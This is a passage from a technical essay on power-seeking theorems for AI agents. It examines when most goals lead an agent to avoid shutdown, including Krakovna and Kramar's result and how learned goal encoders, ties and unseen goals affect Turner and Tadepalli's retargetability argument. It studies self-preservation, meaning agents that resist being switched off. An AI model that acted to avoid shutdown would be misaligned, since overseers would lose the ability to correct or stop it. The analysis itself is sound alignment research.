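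With the slight bias to the ghost, the four tied goals all favour A, and the majority reverses to two to one against fruit. With the opposite bias, all six goals favour fruit. Neither bias changes any probability by more than 0.001. In practice no trained network will produce a probability of exactly 0.5, so small chance differences in training would decide which option all four tied goals favour.

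The theorem for exact rules ignores ties, which is harmless while they stay exact. For a network, it is safer to count every tie in the ideal rule as a goal that might favour A. Requiring more than half the orbit to favour B by over 2ε already does this. The satisficer fails this test for every ε because only a third of its orbit favours B.

A goal that gives every outcome the same value is an extreme case. No swap changes it, so it is the only goal in its orbit. If the agent favours A under this goal, every redirection fails and the orbit has one A-favouring goal and no B-favouring ones. One example is the reward function that is zero everywhere, which Turner and Tadepalli leave out of their analysis because a learner that receives no reward signal in Montezuma's Revenge tends to stay in the first room. The result can still hold for all other reward functions, but a statement about *every*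 orbit is false.

### Does the tendency survive convergence?

Ties also matter for the conjecture mentioned at the start. Suppose a procedure runs for t steps, and for each goal its probabilities approach those of a limiting rule as t grows (pointwise convergence). If the limiting rule has an n-majority for B, Turner and Tadepalli expect that "under rather mild conditions" the procedure has one too after some finite time, but they don't state the conditions. Their motivation is that real training and planning always stop at a finite time.

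They must include some condition on ties. If the biased satisficer's preference for the ghost shrinks over time, from 0.501 to 0.5001 and so on towards 0.5, its limit is the exact satisficer, which has an n-majority for every n. But at every finite time, the ghost wins four goals to two.

The learner with five actions can do something similar, which suggests that this example isn't contrived. If two actions are worth 10 and three are worth nothing, there are ten ways to arrange the rewards. In four of them, A's only action is one of the two good ones, and a perfect maximiser that breaks ties at random ends up in A half the time. In the other six, both good actions are in B. The limiting rule therefore has six goals for B, none for A and four ties, which satisfies the four-to-one majority.

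If the learner starts with a slightly higher estimate for A's action, say 1 instead of 0, it usually tries that action first, finds that it is good, and occasionally never discovers the other good one. In the four tied arrangements it therefore chooses A slightly more than half the time. The excess shrinks with more trials but never reaches zero. At every finite time the count is six to four, well short of four to one. Turner and Tadepalli's proof for this learner allows any starting estimates but relies on symmetry between the actions, which unequal estimates break.

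If the limiting rule has no ties, the conjecture is easy to prove for a single orbit. An orbit contains finitely many goals, so their smallest absolute margin is above zero. After some finite time, every probability in the orbit differs from its limit by less than half that margin. From then on, every margin has the same sign as in the limit, so the count is also the same.

This gives each orbit its own waiting time, and there may be no single time that works for all of them. Value iteration, the paper's main example, shows the problem. This planning method starts with a guess at each state's value and repeatedly improves it. Suppose Pac-Man can go to any of the three endings and stay there, collecting that ending's reward at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each iteration replaces an ending's estimated value with its reward plus 0.9 times the old estimate. Let the initial guess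 be 1 for the ghost and 0 for each fruit.

With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, Pac-Man chooses correctly under all six goals after one iteration. With rewards of one millionth, half a millionth and zero, the initial guess still outweighs the rewards after 100 iterations, and he goes to the ghost under all six goals. He needs 116 iterations to get all six right. Smaller rewards take longer, so however many iterations we run, there are reward functions for which the initial guess alone determines his choice. Turner and Tadepalli hope to show that the effect of random starting values disappears. It does eventually disappear for each reward function without ties, but no fixed number of iterations is enough for all of them.

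The ideal margins in this example are all 1 or −1, but the speed of convergence varies between orbits. In other cases, the speed could be the same in every orbit while the margins keep shrinking from one orbit to the next. One finite time works for all orbits if they share a positive lower bound on the size of their margins and a common rate of convergence. A goal-conditioned policy with a finite list of goals has finitely many orbits, so the longest of their waiting times works for all of them, provided there are no ties.

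### Averages are steadier than counts

Counting goals ignores the size of each margin, which is why a change of 0.001 can flip four goals out of six. The satisficer's average margin over the six goals barely changes, from 0.333 in favour of fruit to 0.332 with the slight bias to the ghost. In general, an average error of ε̄ changes the average margin by at most 2ε̄, whether or not there are ties.

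In a thread about Turner and Tadepalli's paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, a commenter gave a different reason to prefer averages: majorities of goals can form a cycle. The commenter's example is a three-by-three grid of numbers. Divided by six, they are the probabilities that an agent reaches each of three outcomes, X, Y and Z, under each of three goals in the same orbit.

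| Outcome | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Y | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Z | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

X is more likely than Y under two goals out of three, Y is more likely than Z under two, and Z is more likely than X under two. Each is a two-to-one majority of the kind the theorem provides, and the agent is retargetable in each case. So "most goals favour B over A" doesn't give a ranking of outcomes, and majorities for B over A and for C over B don't imply a majority for C over A. Averaged over the goals, no outcome is more likely than another. Tarsney proves a related limit, that neither power nor any other convergent goal ranks every pair of options an agent might face.

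The commenter proposed adding up probabilities over the orbit and strengthening the condition on swaps to match. An agent is *scalar-retargetable* from A to B if a single swap turns every margin of c in A's favour into a margin of at least c in B's favour. The original condition allowed a swap to turn a margin of 1 for A into a margin of only 0.02 for B. If an agent meets the stronger condition, B's total probability over the orbit is at least as large as A's.

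The commenter also proposed a version with n swaps, in which B's total would be at least n times A's. This holds when all probabilities are 0 or 1, but not in general. For example, one goal might have probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and two other goals the reverse. Two swaps redirect the first goal to the other two, each of which favours B by the same margin of 0.2, so n = 2. But B's total is 1.6, which is less than twice A's total of 1.4. The margins in B's favour do add up to at least n times those in A's favour (here 0.4 against 0.2). The idea has had only light checking, and the commenter later noted that extending it beyond rules with 0-or-1 outputs was harder than it had first seemed.

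Scalar-retargetability has a simple approximate version. Let each swap fall short by up to τ, so that a margin of c for A becomes a margin of at least c − τ for B. Then

sum of all margins in the orbit ≥ −τ × |O_A|

For the proof, let C be the sum of the margins in A's favour over O_A. The swapped goals are as numerous as the goals in O_A, so their margins for B add up to at least C − τ × |O_A|. Among the remaining goals, only those in O_A can have negative margins, and these can subtract at most C. Adding the two parts gives the bound. With n swaps that lead to different goals, the same steps give

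sum of all margins in the orbit ≥ (n − 1) × C − n × τ × |O_A|

This is at least zero when τ is no more than (1 − 1/n) times the average margin in O_A. The same factor limited δ. The proof uses only the total shortfall, so τ can be the average shortfall over all the swaps instead of the largest, and the bound tolerates a few complete failures.

Averaging also shows the problem with the robot that passes every flip but stays on for only 51% of its deliveries. Each dock goal has a margin of 1 for A, so with n = 9 the shortfall can be at most 8/9. Deliveries must have a margin of at least 1/9, which means the robot must stay on for at least 56% of them. Its margin is 0.02, and its average over all 100 goals is −0.08.

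The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. If 40 goals have a margin of 1 for B and 60 have a margin of 0.1 for A, the average favours B while most goals favour A. The average is the relevant measure of how often the robot will end up switched off, at least if all goals are equally likely. The commenter later showed that the sum over an orbit captures the preferences shared by every distribution over utility functions that gives shuffled versions of a function the same probability. The argument also works with a smaller set of permutations, as long as reversing or combining permutations in the set always gives another one in the set. An analyst could therefore exchange only goals that are plausible substitutes for each other, such as dock 4 and delivery 37.

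## How does a learned encoder change which goals the policy can tell apart?

The bounds so far take the share of failed swaps as given. If a goal encoder gives a dock goal and a delivery goal the same code, exchanging them can't change what the robot does, so the swap fails. Whether an encoder produces such pairs depends on how it learns and how long the code is.

### How encoders learn

In universal value function approximators, training adjusts the state and goal embeddings until their combination gives the right value for each state and goal. The combination is often an inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results.

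An untrained agent hardly ever reaches its assigned goal, so at first there is almost no reward to learn from. Hindsight relabelling, the method of *Hindsight Experience Replay*, addresses this by replacing the assigned goal with a state the agent did reach. If the robot was sent to delivery 37 and ended up at dock 4, the run becomes a successful example of going to dock 4. How often a goal occurs in training therefore depends on how often the recorded runs reached it.

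*Dual Goal Representations* builds its encoder from a value function of this kind. It describes a goal by its temporal distance from every state, which in a deterministic environment is the length of the shortest path. A practical code can't list every distance, so the method trains a value function of the form ψ(s)·φ(g) and uses φ(g) as the goal code for a separate policy. The paper proves that two observations of the same underlying state have the same list of distances, so two photographs of one tidy table would ideally get the same code. Merging them is harmless because both show the same outcome.

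Contrastive encoders learn from comparisons instead. Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard version. One network encodes a state and action, another encodes a goal, and the inner product of the two codes is a score f(s, a, g). Training raises the score when g is a state that the agent reached later in the same run, and lowers it when g comes from a random run. With unlimited data and capacity, the best score is

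f(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)]

where p(g | s, a) is how often g follows that state and action, and p(g) is how often g occurs overall. Two goals need different codes only if this ratio differs for some state and action. Suppose dock 4 and delivery 37 share an alcove, and the recorded robot went to either one with equal probability after entering. The ratios then agree everywhere outside the alcove, so only the few examples recorded inside it push the codes apart.

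### Turning a reward into a code

Forward-backward representations accept any reward function as a goal. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced them, and *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) refined the training. The method learns two functions, one of which is a state embedding that the papers call B(s). Here b(s) denotes that embedding, because B already denotes the larger set of outcomes.

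The method starts from a count of future visits. For a given policy, let M(s, a, s′) be the expected number of later visits to s′ after taking action a in state s, with distant visits discounted. The value of the action under a reward r is then the sum of M(s, a, s′) × r(s′) over all states s′. The method approximates the visits by a product:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·b(s′) × ρ(s′)

Here z is the code of the policy in question, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that s′ makes up. Putting this into the sum gives

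value of action a ≈ F(s, a, z)·E[b(s′) r(s′)]

where E is the average over the training data. The average doesn't depend on the state or action, so it can serve as the goal code, z = E[b(s) r(s)]. The policy takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. To reach a single state g, one can simply use z = b(g).

Training uses no rewards. It draws random codes and recorded transitions, then adjusts F and b together until the predicted visits are consistent from one step to the next. If the product of F and b matched the visits exactly for every code, the policy would be optimal for every reward function. In a continuous environment, an exact match would take infinitely many numbers per code.

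### What a finite code loses

The map from r to z is linear, so it is easy to find which differences between rewards it discards. With 100 states, a reward function has 100 numbers. A code of 50 numbers must then ignore at least 50 independent ways of changing the reward, and two rewards that differ only in those ways get the same code and the same behaviour. A theorem in the 2021 paper shows that, for a given b and with everything else learned perfectly, the policy is optimal for the reward function closest to r among those built from the entries of b (the projection of r onto their span).

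Suppose Pac-Man's code is a single number, b is 1 for the ghost, 1 for the cherry and −2 for the apple, and the three endings appear equally often in the data. The code is then a third of the ghost's reward, plus a third of the cherry's, minus two thirds of the apple's.

| Goals (ghost, cherry, apple) | Code | Reward the policy maximises |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, 0) and (5, 10, 0) | 5 | (2.5, 2.5, −5) |
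| (10, 0, 5) and (0, 10, 5) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (5, 0, 10) and (0, 5, 10) | −5 | (−2.5, −2.5, 5) |

Swapping the ghost and cherry never changes the code, so this swap can't redirect Pac-Man under any goal. He goes to the apple for the two goals in the bottom row. For the other four, the ghost ties with a fruit, and where he goes depends on accidents of training. If he goes to the ghost in those four cases, he chooses fruit for only two of the six goals, instead of four. A second number, b, equal to 1 for the ghost, −1 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, would restore all six choices.

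In general, swapping the rewards of states i and j changes the code by

(r(j) − r(i)) × (ρ(i) b(i) − ρ(j) b(j))

The swap has no effect on the policy if the second bracket is zero, even when the two rewards are very different. The bracket is also small when both states are rare in the data, so swapping their rewards barely changes the code. Rescaling the code fixes this if the goal is a single target state, but not if the reward function also has large values in common states.

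Estimating the code from samples loses more information about the goal. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) compute the code for each test task from its rewards in 5,120 random states. This suits tasks such as running, where the reward varies from state to state. But if only one recorded state in 10,000 satisfies a goal, about 60% of such samples would include no state that satisfies it. The sampled rewards would then all be zero, and the goal would get the same code as no goal. Using b(g) directly avoids this problem.

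Designers also discard information on purpose. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) notes that covering all possible rewards generally requires long codes, and that designers can instead train b on only the features that matter. In its maze environment, these are the x and y coordinates. If the delivery robot's designers also trained b on only these coordinates, "be at dock 4, switched off" and "be at dock 4, switched on" would have identical codes.

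Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that different rewards can call for the same behaviour, so a shared code is not always a mistake. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, and standard forward-backward methods rescale their codes to a fixed length, so a reward and its double get the same code. Length does affect behaviour in the soft variant that Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) propose in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*. A code of zero gives a uniformly random policy, and codes with a length near 1 give almost deterministic ones. A swap can therefore still work when the code is short, but with a much smaller margin.

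### Different codes can still be too similar

Even short codes can be different for every target state. Two numbers are enough to place the robot's 100 targets at different points on a circle, 3.6 degrees apart. But the encoding loses precision. By the projection theorem, the policy acts as if the reward for delivery 37 were spread around the circle, falling off as the cosine of the angle from delivery 37. If the reward at delivery 37 is 1, its two neighbours on the circle get 0.998.

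Suppose one of these neighbours is dock 4, which is ten steps closer to the robot than delivery 37 or any other target. The robot stays at whichever target it reaches and collects that target's reward at every step, and the corridors give no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that starts ten steps later is worth only 0.904 times as much. The dock's reward of 0.998 is greater than 0.904, so the robot switches itself off when told to deliver, even though the two goals have different codes.

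We can make the peak sharper by lengthening the code with pairs of numbers that go round the circle twice, three times and so on as we pass through the targets once. The dock's share falls to 0.926 with 20 numbers and to 0.896 with 24, which is low enough for the robot to deliver.

Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, call this loss of precision reward blurring. They address it by computing the code in blocks. The first block is an average E[b₁(s) r(s)], as before. The second is E[b₂(s, z₁) r(s)], whose embedding depends on the first block's result z₁. If the first block shows that the reward lies in the top-left corner of the maze, the second can use features that separate positions within that corner. In theory, two blocks are enough to represent any mapping from rewards to codes. In practice, the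 change improved a simulated robot arm's goal-reaching by 15% in relative terms, but had moderate effects overall. Cetin and colleagues conclude that limits on what the code can express were not the main obstacle in the environments they tested.

### When merged goals reverse the count

When a learned encoder gives several goals the same code, the effect on the theorem depends on which goals share it. For example, a robot with one docking goal and nine delivery goals reaches its target whenever the goal has its own code.

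| Goals that share a code | What the robot does given that code | Goals favouring A | Goals favouring B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (no shared code) | 1 | 9 |
| All nine deliveries | Makes one of the deliveries | 1 | 9 |
| The dock and four deliveries | Docks | 5 | 5 |
| The dock and five deliveries | Docks | 6 | 4 |
| The dock and five deliveries | Makes one of the deliveries | 0 | 10 |

If the encoder merges all nine deliveries, the robot goes to the same address whichever one a customer asks for, which makes it nearly useless to its customers. Every delivery goal still keeps it switched on, so the count remains one goal that switches it off and nine that keep it on. Merging five deliveries with the dock can change that count to six and four. In that case, if a tester started from the dock goal and tried all nine swaps, five would fail. That is 56%, which is over the 44% limit for n =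 9.

The last two rows have the same encoder, so the encoder alone doesn't determine the count. Suppose hindsight relabelling made the dock the goal in 20% of training examples and each delivery the goal in about 9%. Given the code they share, the goal is the dock with probability 31% and each of the five deliveries with probability 14%. A policy that maximises its chance of reaching the right target therefore docks, and the count is six to four in favour of A. A policy that imitates the recorded runs docks 31% of the time and makes a delivery 69% of the time, so it favours B under all ten goals.

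If every target is equally common in training, discounting favours the one that is quickest to reach. That target could often be shutdown, since a robot can usually switch off sooner than it can finish a job. Such mergers would then cause errors in A's direction, the kind that weakens the theorem.

Encoders based on temporal distance may be prone to merging A and B. Suppose the robot can only switch off at dock 4 after arriving there switched on. From any state in which it is still on, "at dock 4, off" is then one step further away than "at dock 4, on". The lists of distances to these two goals differ sharply only in the entry for the switched-off state at dock 4, from which the robot can never turn back on. A code that uses distances from a random sample of states will probably leave this entry out. The two codes would still differ by one step in every entry, but an approximate encoder could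 easily lose that difference.

### What exact equivariance would require

An equivariant network would handle every permitted swap in the same way, and this places a condition on both the encoder and the policy. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which each symmetry acts on a network's inputs and outputs through fixed invertible matrices. For a goal-conditioned policy and a goal swap φ, there must be a matrix T that depends on φ but not on the goal, such that

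e(φ·g) = T e(g) for every goal g

π(φ·a | φ·s, T c) = π(a | s, c) for every state s, action a and code c

Swapping goals must change the encoder's codes for them by a fixed transformation, and the policy must map the transformed code to the correspondingly transformed action.

If this has to hold for every permutation of the robot's 100 targets, a code with fewer than 99 numbers can't do it without giving all the targets the same code. To see why, write b(1), …, b(100) for the target codes. If they span fewer than 99 dimensions, there are weights c₁, …, c₁₀₀, not all equal, for which the weighted sum of the codes is zero. Pick two targets i and j with different weights. Applying the matrix for their swap gives another weighted sum equal to zero, in which b(i) and b(j) have changed places. Subtracting one sum from the other leaves

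(cᵢ − cⱼ) × (b(i) − b(j)) = 0

so b(i) equals b(j). By the symmetry, the same is true of every other pair.

Of these permutations, the theorem requires only the nine that swap the docks with a batch of deliveries and keep the numbering within each batch. A code can use nine numbers to identify the batch, counting the docks as a tenth batch, and one more to give the target's position in it. Each swap then multiplies the first nine numbers by a fixed matrix and leaves the last one unchanged, so ten numbers are enough.

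If the transformation doesn't have to be linear, the 100 codes only have to be different from one another, because a lookup table could swap them in any way. Retargetability then depends entirely on whether the policy responds correctly to each code.

### What experiments have found about goal codes

The experiments on goal codes mostly measure how often an agent reaches its target. They show how strongly the choice of code affects behaviour, but they can't give a swap failure rate because they don't record whether a failure moved the agent from B to A.

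*Dual Goal Representations* compared six codes on 13 simulated tasks in which the agent receives exact positions instead of images. It used the same policy-learning algorithm throughout, with eight training runs for each combination of code and task. These percentages are the average success rate over all tasks and the success rates on three tasks where the codes differ widely.

| Goal code | Point in a medium maze | Four-legged robot dribbling a ball | Arm moving two cubes | Average of 13 tasks |
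|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw goal, no encoder | 78 | 47 | 35 | 34 |
| Information bottleneck | 69 | 34 | 33 | 35 |
| Distance metric | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Contrastive | 3 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Self-predictive | 37 | 11 | 6 | 19 |
| Dual | 76 | 31 | 60 | 41 |

The maze results show that an encoder can make a simple goal unusable. The policy succeeds 78% of the time when it receives the goal directly and never when it receives the distance-metric code. The code may have merged the goals, or it may have kept them apart in a form the policy couldn't learn to use. A smaller experiment in the same paper, on a light-switching puzzle, shows that form matters. The exact dual code and the raw description were both unique for each goal, so they carried the same information, but the agent learned much faster when it received both the goal and its current state in the dual code.

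On two puzzles where the agent receives images, all five learned encoders scored 0, while a network given the raw goal images scored 22 and 65. That network stacked the current and goal images and processed them together. When the researchers made it process them separately, it also scored 0. The difference therefore came from encoding the goal separately, which can destroy distinctions that a network could use if it processed the goal and current state together.

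Results from 2026 suggest that, in mazes, a code needs to do little more than identify the goal. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* replaced a learned dual code with exact shortest-path distances and kept everything else fixed. On a large maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the success rate was 32.2% with the learned code, 30.0% with the exact one, and 31.9% with random numbers that differed for each maze cell but contained no information about distance. Adding noise until the code ranked distant goals in roughly reverse order also made no detectable difference.

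This is encouraging for approximate retargetability, because a random code keeps neighbouring goals as far apart as distant ones. It also suggests that confusion between goals caused few of the failures. Adding a random code for the agent's position, instead of its goal, raised success by about 40 points. A version that needed only the agent's coordinates raised it from 32.2% to 83.9%. Goal codes still had some effect. Once the agent had the improved position input, using the learned goal code instead of the raw goal raised success by 12.9 points. The tests used only five goals per maze, so they could have missed a few confused pairs among many possible goals. The benefits also did not transfer to tasks in which an arm moves objects.

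Longer codes can make the policy worse, even though they lose less information about the reward. Bendib and colleagues trained policies with codes of between 50 and 1,000 numbers on three simulated bodies. When they drew training codes uniformly from all directions, as is usual, performance often fell rapidly above 100 numbers, and policies for two of the bodies failed almost completely at 750 and 1,000.

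They explain this by comparing how well different policies score under a random code. The average variance of these scores is

(λ₁ + … + λ_d) / d

where d is the length of the code and the λs measure how much the agent's possible behaviours vary in each direction. If the behaviours vary in only ten directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the result is 0.2 for a code of 50 numbers but 0.01 for a code of 1,000. Most random codes then reward every behaviour almost equally, so the policy learns little about how to respond to them. The encoder may assign different codes to two goals, but the policy can still treat them alike.

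Their remedy is to take training codes from recorded behaviour. They cut the recorded runs into pieces, add up the discounted features in each piece, and rescale the result into the code under which that piece scores highest. Training on codes drawn from a distribution fitted to these examples improved performance by 20% on average, and by more in high dimensions. Mixing in uniformly drawn codes mostly made the results worse. The method can't recover rewards that the features don't capture, and it may neglect behaviours that are rare in the data. The balance between docking and delivering in the delivery robot's logs would therefore affect which swaps work.

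Noise can also change the code. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) added random noise to the observations that a forward-backward agent used to compute its code, and the agent misidentified the task.

### Networks with built-in symmetry

Some architectures guarantee a form of equivariance instead of relying on training to produce it. Tangri and colleagues built one for robot arms working on a table, where rotating the whole scene should rotate the correct action with it. They prove that the optimal goal-conditioned policy is equivariant whenever the environment is.

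Their network uses eight rotations, 45 degrees apart. For tasks with exact positions, the goal code is 64 groups of eight numbers. Rotating the goal by 45 degrees moves every number in a group one place along, so (x₀, x₁, …, x₇) becomes (x₇, x₀, …, x₆). This shift is the fixed transformation T from the definition of equivariance. When the whole scene rotates, the code for the state and action shifts in the same way as the goal code, so the inner product of the two codes stays the same.

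They compared this with an ordinary contrastive network on small datasets of recorded behaviour. The table gives success rates averaged over four training runs.

| Task | Recorded demonstrations | Ordinary network | Equivariant network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 5 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Reaching | 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Pushing (Fetch arm) | 10 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Pushing (Fetch arm) | 50 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
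| Pushing (Sawyer arm) | 10 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Pushing (Sawyer arm) | 50 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The gains are largest with few demonstrations, as expected if the built-in symmetry replaces examples the ordinary network needs. The demonstrations came from policies trained with the equivariant method, which may have favored that method. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) cites several other studies in which built-in symmetry led to faster learning and better performance.

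In another experiment, Tangri and colleagues collapsed each group of eight numbers into one that rotation doesn't change, so a goal and its rotated copies all had the same code. For any given state and action, the network then gave all eight goals the same score. It learned much less efficiently than the version that kept the groups intact.

The symmetry doesn't have to be exact to help. In the image-based tasks, the camera was slightly tilted, so rotating the scene didn't exactly rotate the picture, but the equivariant network still did better. It lost its advantage on one task where the goal's position hardly varied, and an ordinary network that scored goals by the distance between codes did best.

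An equivariant network can guarantee that some of the goal swaps in the power-seeking theorem work. Suppose a robot starts in the centre of a round room with eight targets around the edge, and the northern one switches it off. If nothing the robot can observe marks the northern target as different, an equivariant network is equally likely to reach each target when given it as the goal. So if the northern goal leads to shutdown more often than not, rotating that goal to any of the other seven targets redirects the robot to one that keeps it on, which gives n = 7. This holds even if the network is badly trained.

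The guarantee depends on the starting position, because the symmetry rotates the robot's state as well as its goal. If the robot starts next to the northern target, the architecture's guarantee does not cover rotating the goal alone. Most of the swaps in the delivery example are also not rotations. Moving the building cannot swap dock 4 with delivery 37 and leave everything else in place, so a rotation-equivariant network could still confuse the two.

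## What happens with goals the network was not trained on?

The orbit in the power-seeking theorem contains every permuted goal, including goals the network was not trained on. An equivariant architecture can make a few swaps work for those goals, but an ordinary network has no such guarantee. Suppose the delivery robot was trained on all ten docks but only 30 of its 90 addresses, because the other 60 are in a wing that opened later. We can exclude the 60 new addresses from the count, or include them and accept that some swaps will fail.

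### Which goals should count?

Leaving out the untrained goals restricts Θ to the 40 trained ones. Swaps into the new wing then break the condition that a swapped goal must be an allowed input. Only three batches of ten deliveries remain, so n falls from 9 to 3 and the guaranteed share falls from 90% to 75%. If the robot had trained on only nine deliveries, there would be no complete batch, and the ten docks would outnumber the deliveries.

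Restricting the theorem to trained goals works much worse for general reward functions. If training used a random million of the roughly 10^158 shuffled versions of one reward function over 100 states, any fixed swap would take almost all of them outside the million, so the theorem would not apply. Most of the trained goals might still favour B, but we would have to check them to find out.

If we keep all 100 goals, every unfamiliar goal that the robot mishandles can cause failed swaps. B keeps its lead as long as fewer than 40 of the 60 new deliveries end in A. The tolerance worked out earlier also gives a level of training coverage above which unfamiliar goals can't reverse the majority, whatever the network does with them. If the network handles every trained goal correctly, training must cover more than

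(n + 3) / (2(n + 1))

of the orbit. This is 83% at n = 2, 70% at n = 4 and 60% at n = 9, and it never falls below half. The robot's 40% is well short, so its majority depends on how it responds to unfamiliar goals.

### Krakovna and Kramar's theorem

Krakovna and Kramar also restrict the count, but to goals that fit the agent's training, whether or not it was trained on them. Their agent has no goal input and trains on a single reward function. They assume that it learns a goal, which they simplify to a reward function that may differ from the one it trained on.

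We can divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the agent's action in each visited state has the highest expected reward. All of these goals explain the agent's behaviour in training equally well.

Shuffling the rewards of unseen states gives another goal in this set, but only if we judge "highest expected reward" on the training data alone. If the agent could have left its usual path for a nearby unseen state, moving a large reward to that state would mean the usual path no longer had the highest expected reward, so the shuffled goal would fall outside the set. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't get from the new situation back to a training state, but they don't rule out a route from a training state to the new situation.

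In the shutdown setting, the trained agent reaches an unseen state where one action always leads to a terminal shutdown state, also unseen. The set A contains only this action and B contains all the others, so favouring B means not shutting down at this step. All rewards are nonnegative.

Each swap exchanges the shutdown reward with the reward of a state the agent can keep revisiting, and n is the number of such states whose discounted visit count V is above 1. Krakovna and Kramar call a state recurrent if some policy is certain to return to it. If the agent can be sure of reaching such a state, a single policy can both reach it and keep returning. The agent heads towards the state until it reaches a point from which the returning policy is certain to arrive, then switches to that policy. It visits the state infinitely many times, so V grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches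 1.

Suppose an agent that declines to shut down can reach four rooms, which are 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps away along one-way corridors. The agent can stay in whichever room it enters. A room k steps away has V = γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor | Rooms with V above 1 | n | Guaranteed share of goals that avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 step away | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | 1 and 5 steps away | 2 | 2/3 |
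| 0.9 | All four | 4 | 4/5 |

The general result is that at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar list six assumptions that they would like later work to relax or test:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
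- The discount factor is high.
- No training state is reachable from the new situation.

The second assumption lets us treat a share of goals as a probability. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is relevant to the first two assumptions. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze, or two different ones in successive stages, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Nothing in training determined which object an agent should choose, but the choices were fairly consistent. A model that gave each object a single score predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

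This fits the assumption that agents learn something like a goal, at least in small mazes, but it counts against the goal being drawn at random from those that fit the training. Some of those goals were much more likely to emerge than others. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second.

### Why these swaps are hard for a goal encoder

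In Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, the swapped goals are alternatives that training might have produced, and no network has to process them. In a goal-conditioned policy, the swapped goal is an input that the encoder has to turn into a code, even though the swap involves only states that the network has never visited.

Retargeting can fail completely with forward-backward representations. Their usual code, z = E[b(s) r(s)], averages reward-weighted state embeddings b(s) over the training data, so states missing from the data contribute nothing. If we swap the rewards of two unseen states, neither the code nor the policy changes. If the robot shuts down in the new situation under one goal, it will therefore shut down under all n swapped versions, and δ is 100%. The swapped goals stay in the training-compatible set because the training data contain no trace of the difference between them, and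 the swap doesn't affect the encoder's output for the same reason.

Designers can avoid this by computing the average over a fresh sample that includes the new states, or by using b(g) directly when the goal is a single state g. The code then depends on b's outputs for states it was not trained on. These outputs may separate shutdown from the other new states, but training doesn't ensure it.

The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal in the unseen states. A network would have to navigate to a recurrent state through states it has never seen. Research on generalization in goal-conditioned agents usually studies an easier problem, in which the individual states are familiar and only the combination of start and goal is new.

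### How well do agents reach new goals?

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that train on nearby goals and then face distant ones. They prove that a policy's success can extend to any distance if the policy is optimal for short trips everywhere and chooses actions using a learned distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Such a policy takes the same action towards a distant goal as towards a suitable waypoint, so if it is optimal up to a given distance, it is also optimal up to twice that distance, and so on. The result does not cover completely unseen states.

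Real networks lose some success each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues call the fraction that remains η. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.5 for networks that measured straight-line distance between codes, and about 0.8 for a network built to obey the triangle inequality. They also trained simulated four-legged robots on goals up to 10 metres away and tested them on goals farther away, and no method generalized perfectly.

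We can use η to work out which swaps fail in the worst case, where every failed delivery leaves the robot switched off. A delivery goal then favours B only if the robot succeeds more than half the time. If success is perfect at the training distance, η = 0.8 gives a success rate of 51% after three doublings of distance and 41% after four. Swaps to deliveries eight times as far away would therefore still work, but swaps to deliveries sixteen times as far away would fail. With η = 0.5, the success rate falls to 50% at the first doubling, which is already a tie.

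Training data can also cover every part of a route without containing the whole route. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) built *OGBench*, a benchmark of 85 datasets, to test generalization to such routes, among other kinds of generalization. For each task, they gave the agent five test goals and averaged the results over eight training runs (four when the agent saw images). These are the success rates, in percent, for a four-legged robot in three mazes, controlled by a method that first picks a nearby subgoal and then heads for it.

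| Recorded data | Medium maze | Large maze | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long trips between random places | 96 | 91 | 65 |
| Short trips of at most four cells | 94 | 67 | 2 |
| Noisy, random exploration | 37 | 4 | not tested |

In the medium maze, the robot does almost as well by joining short trips as by learning from long ones. In the giant maze, where a route may combine as many as eight short trips, it almost always fails. The goals in the second row are no harder than those in the first.

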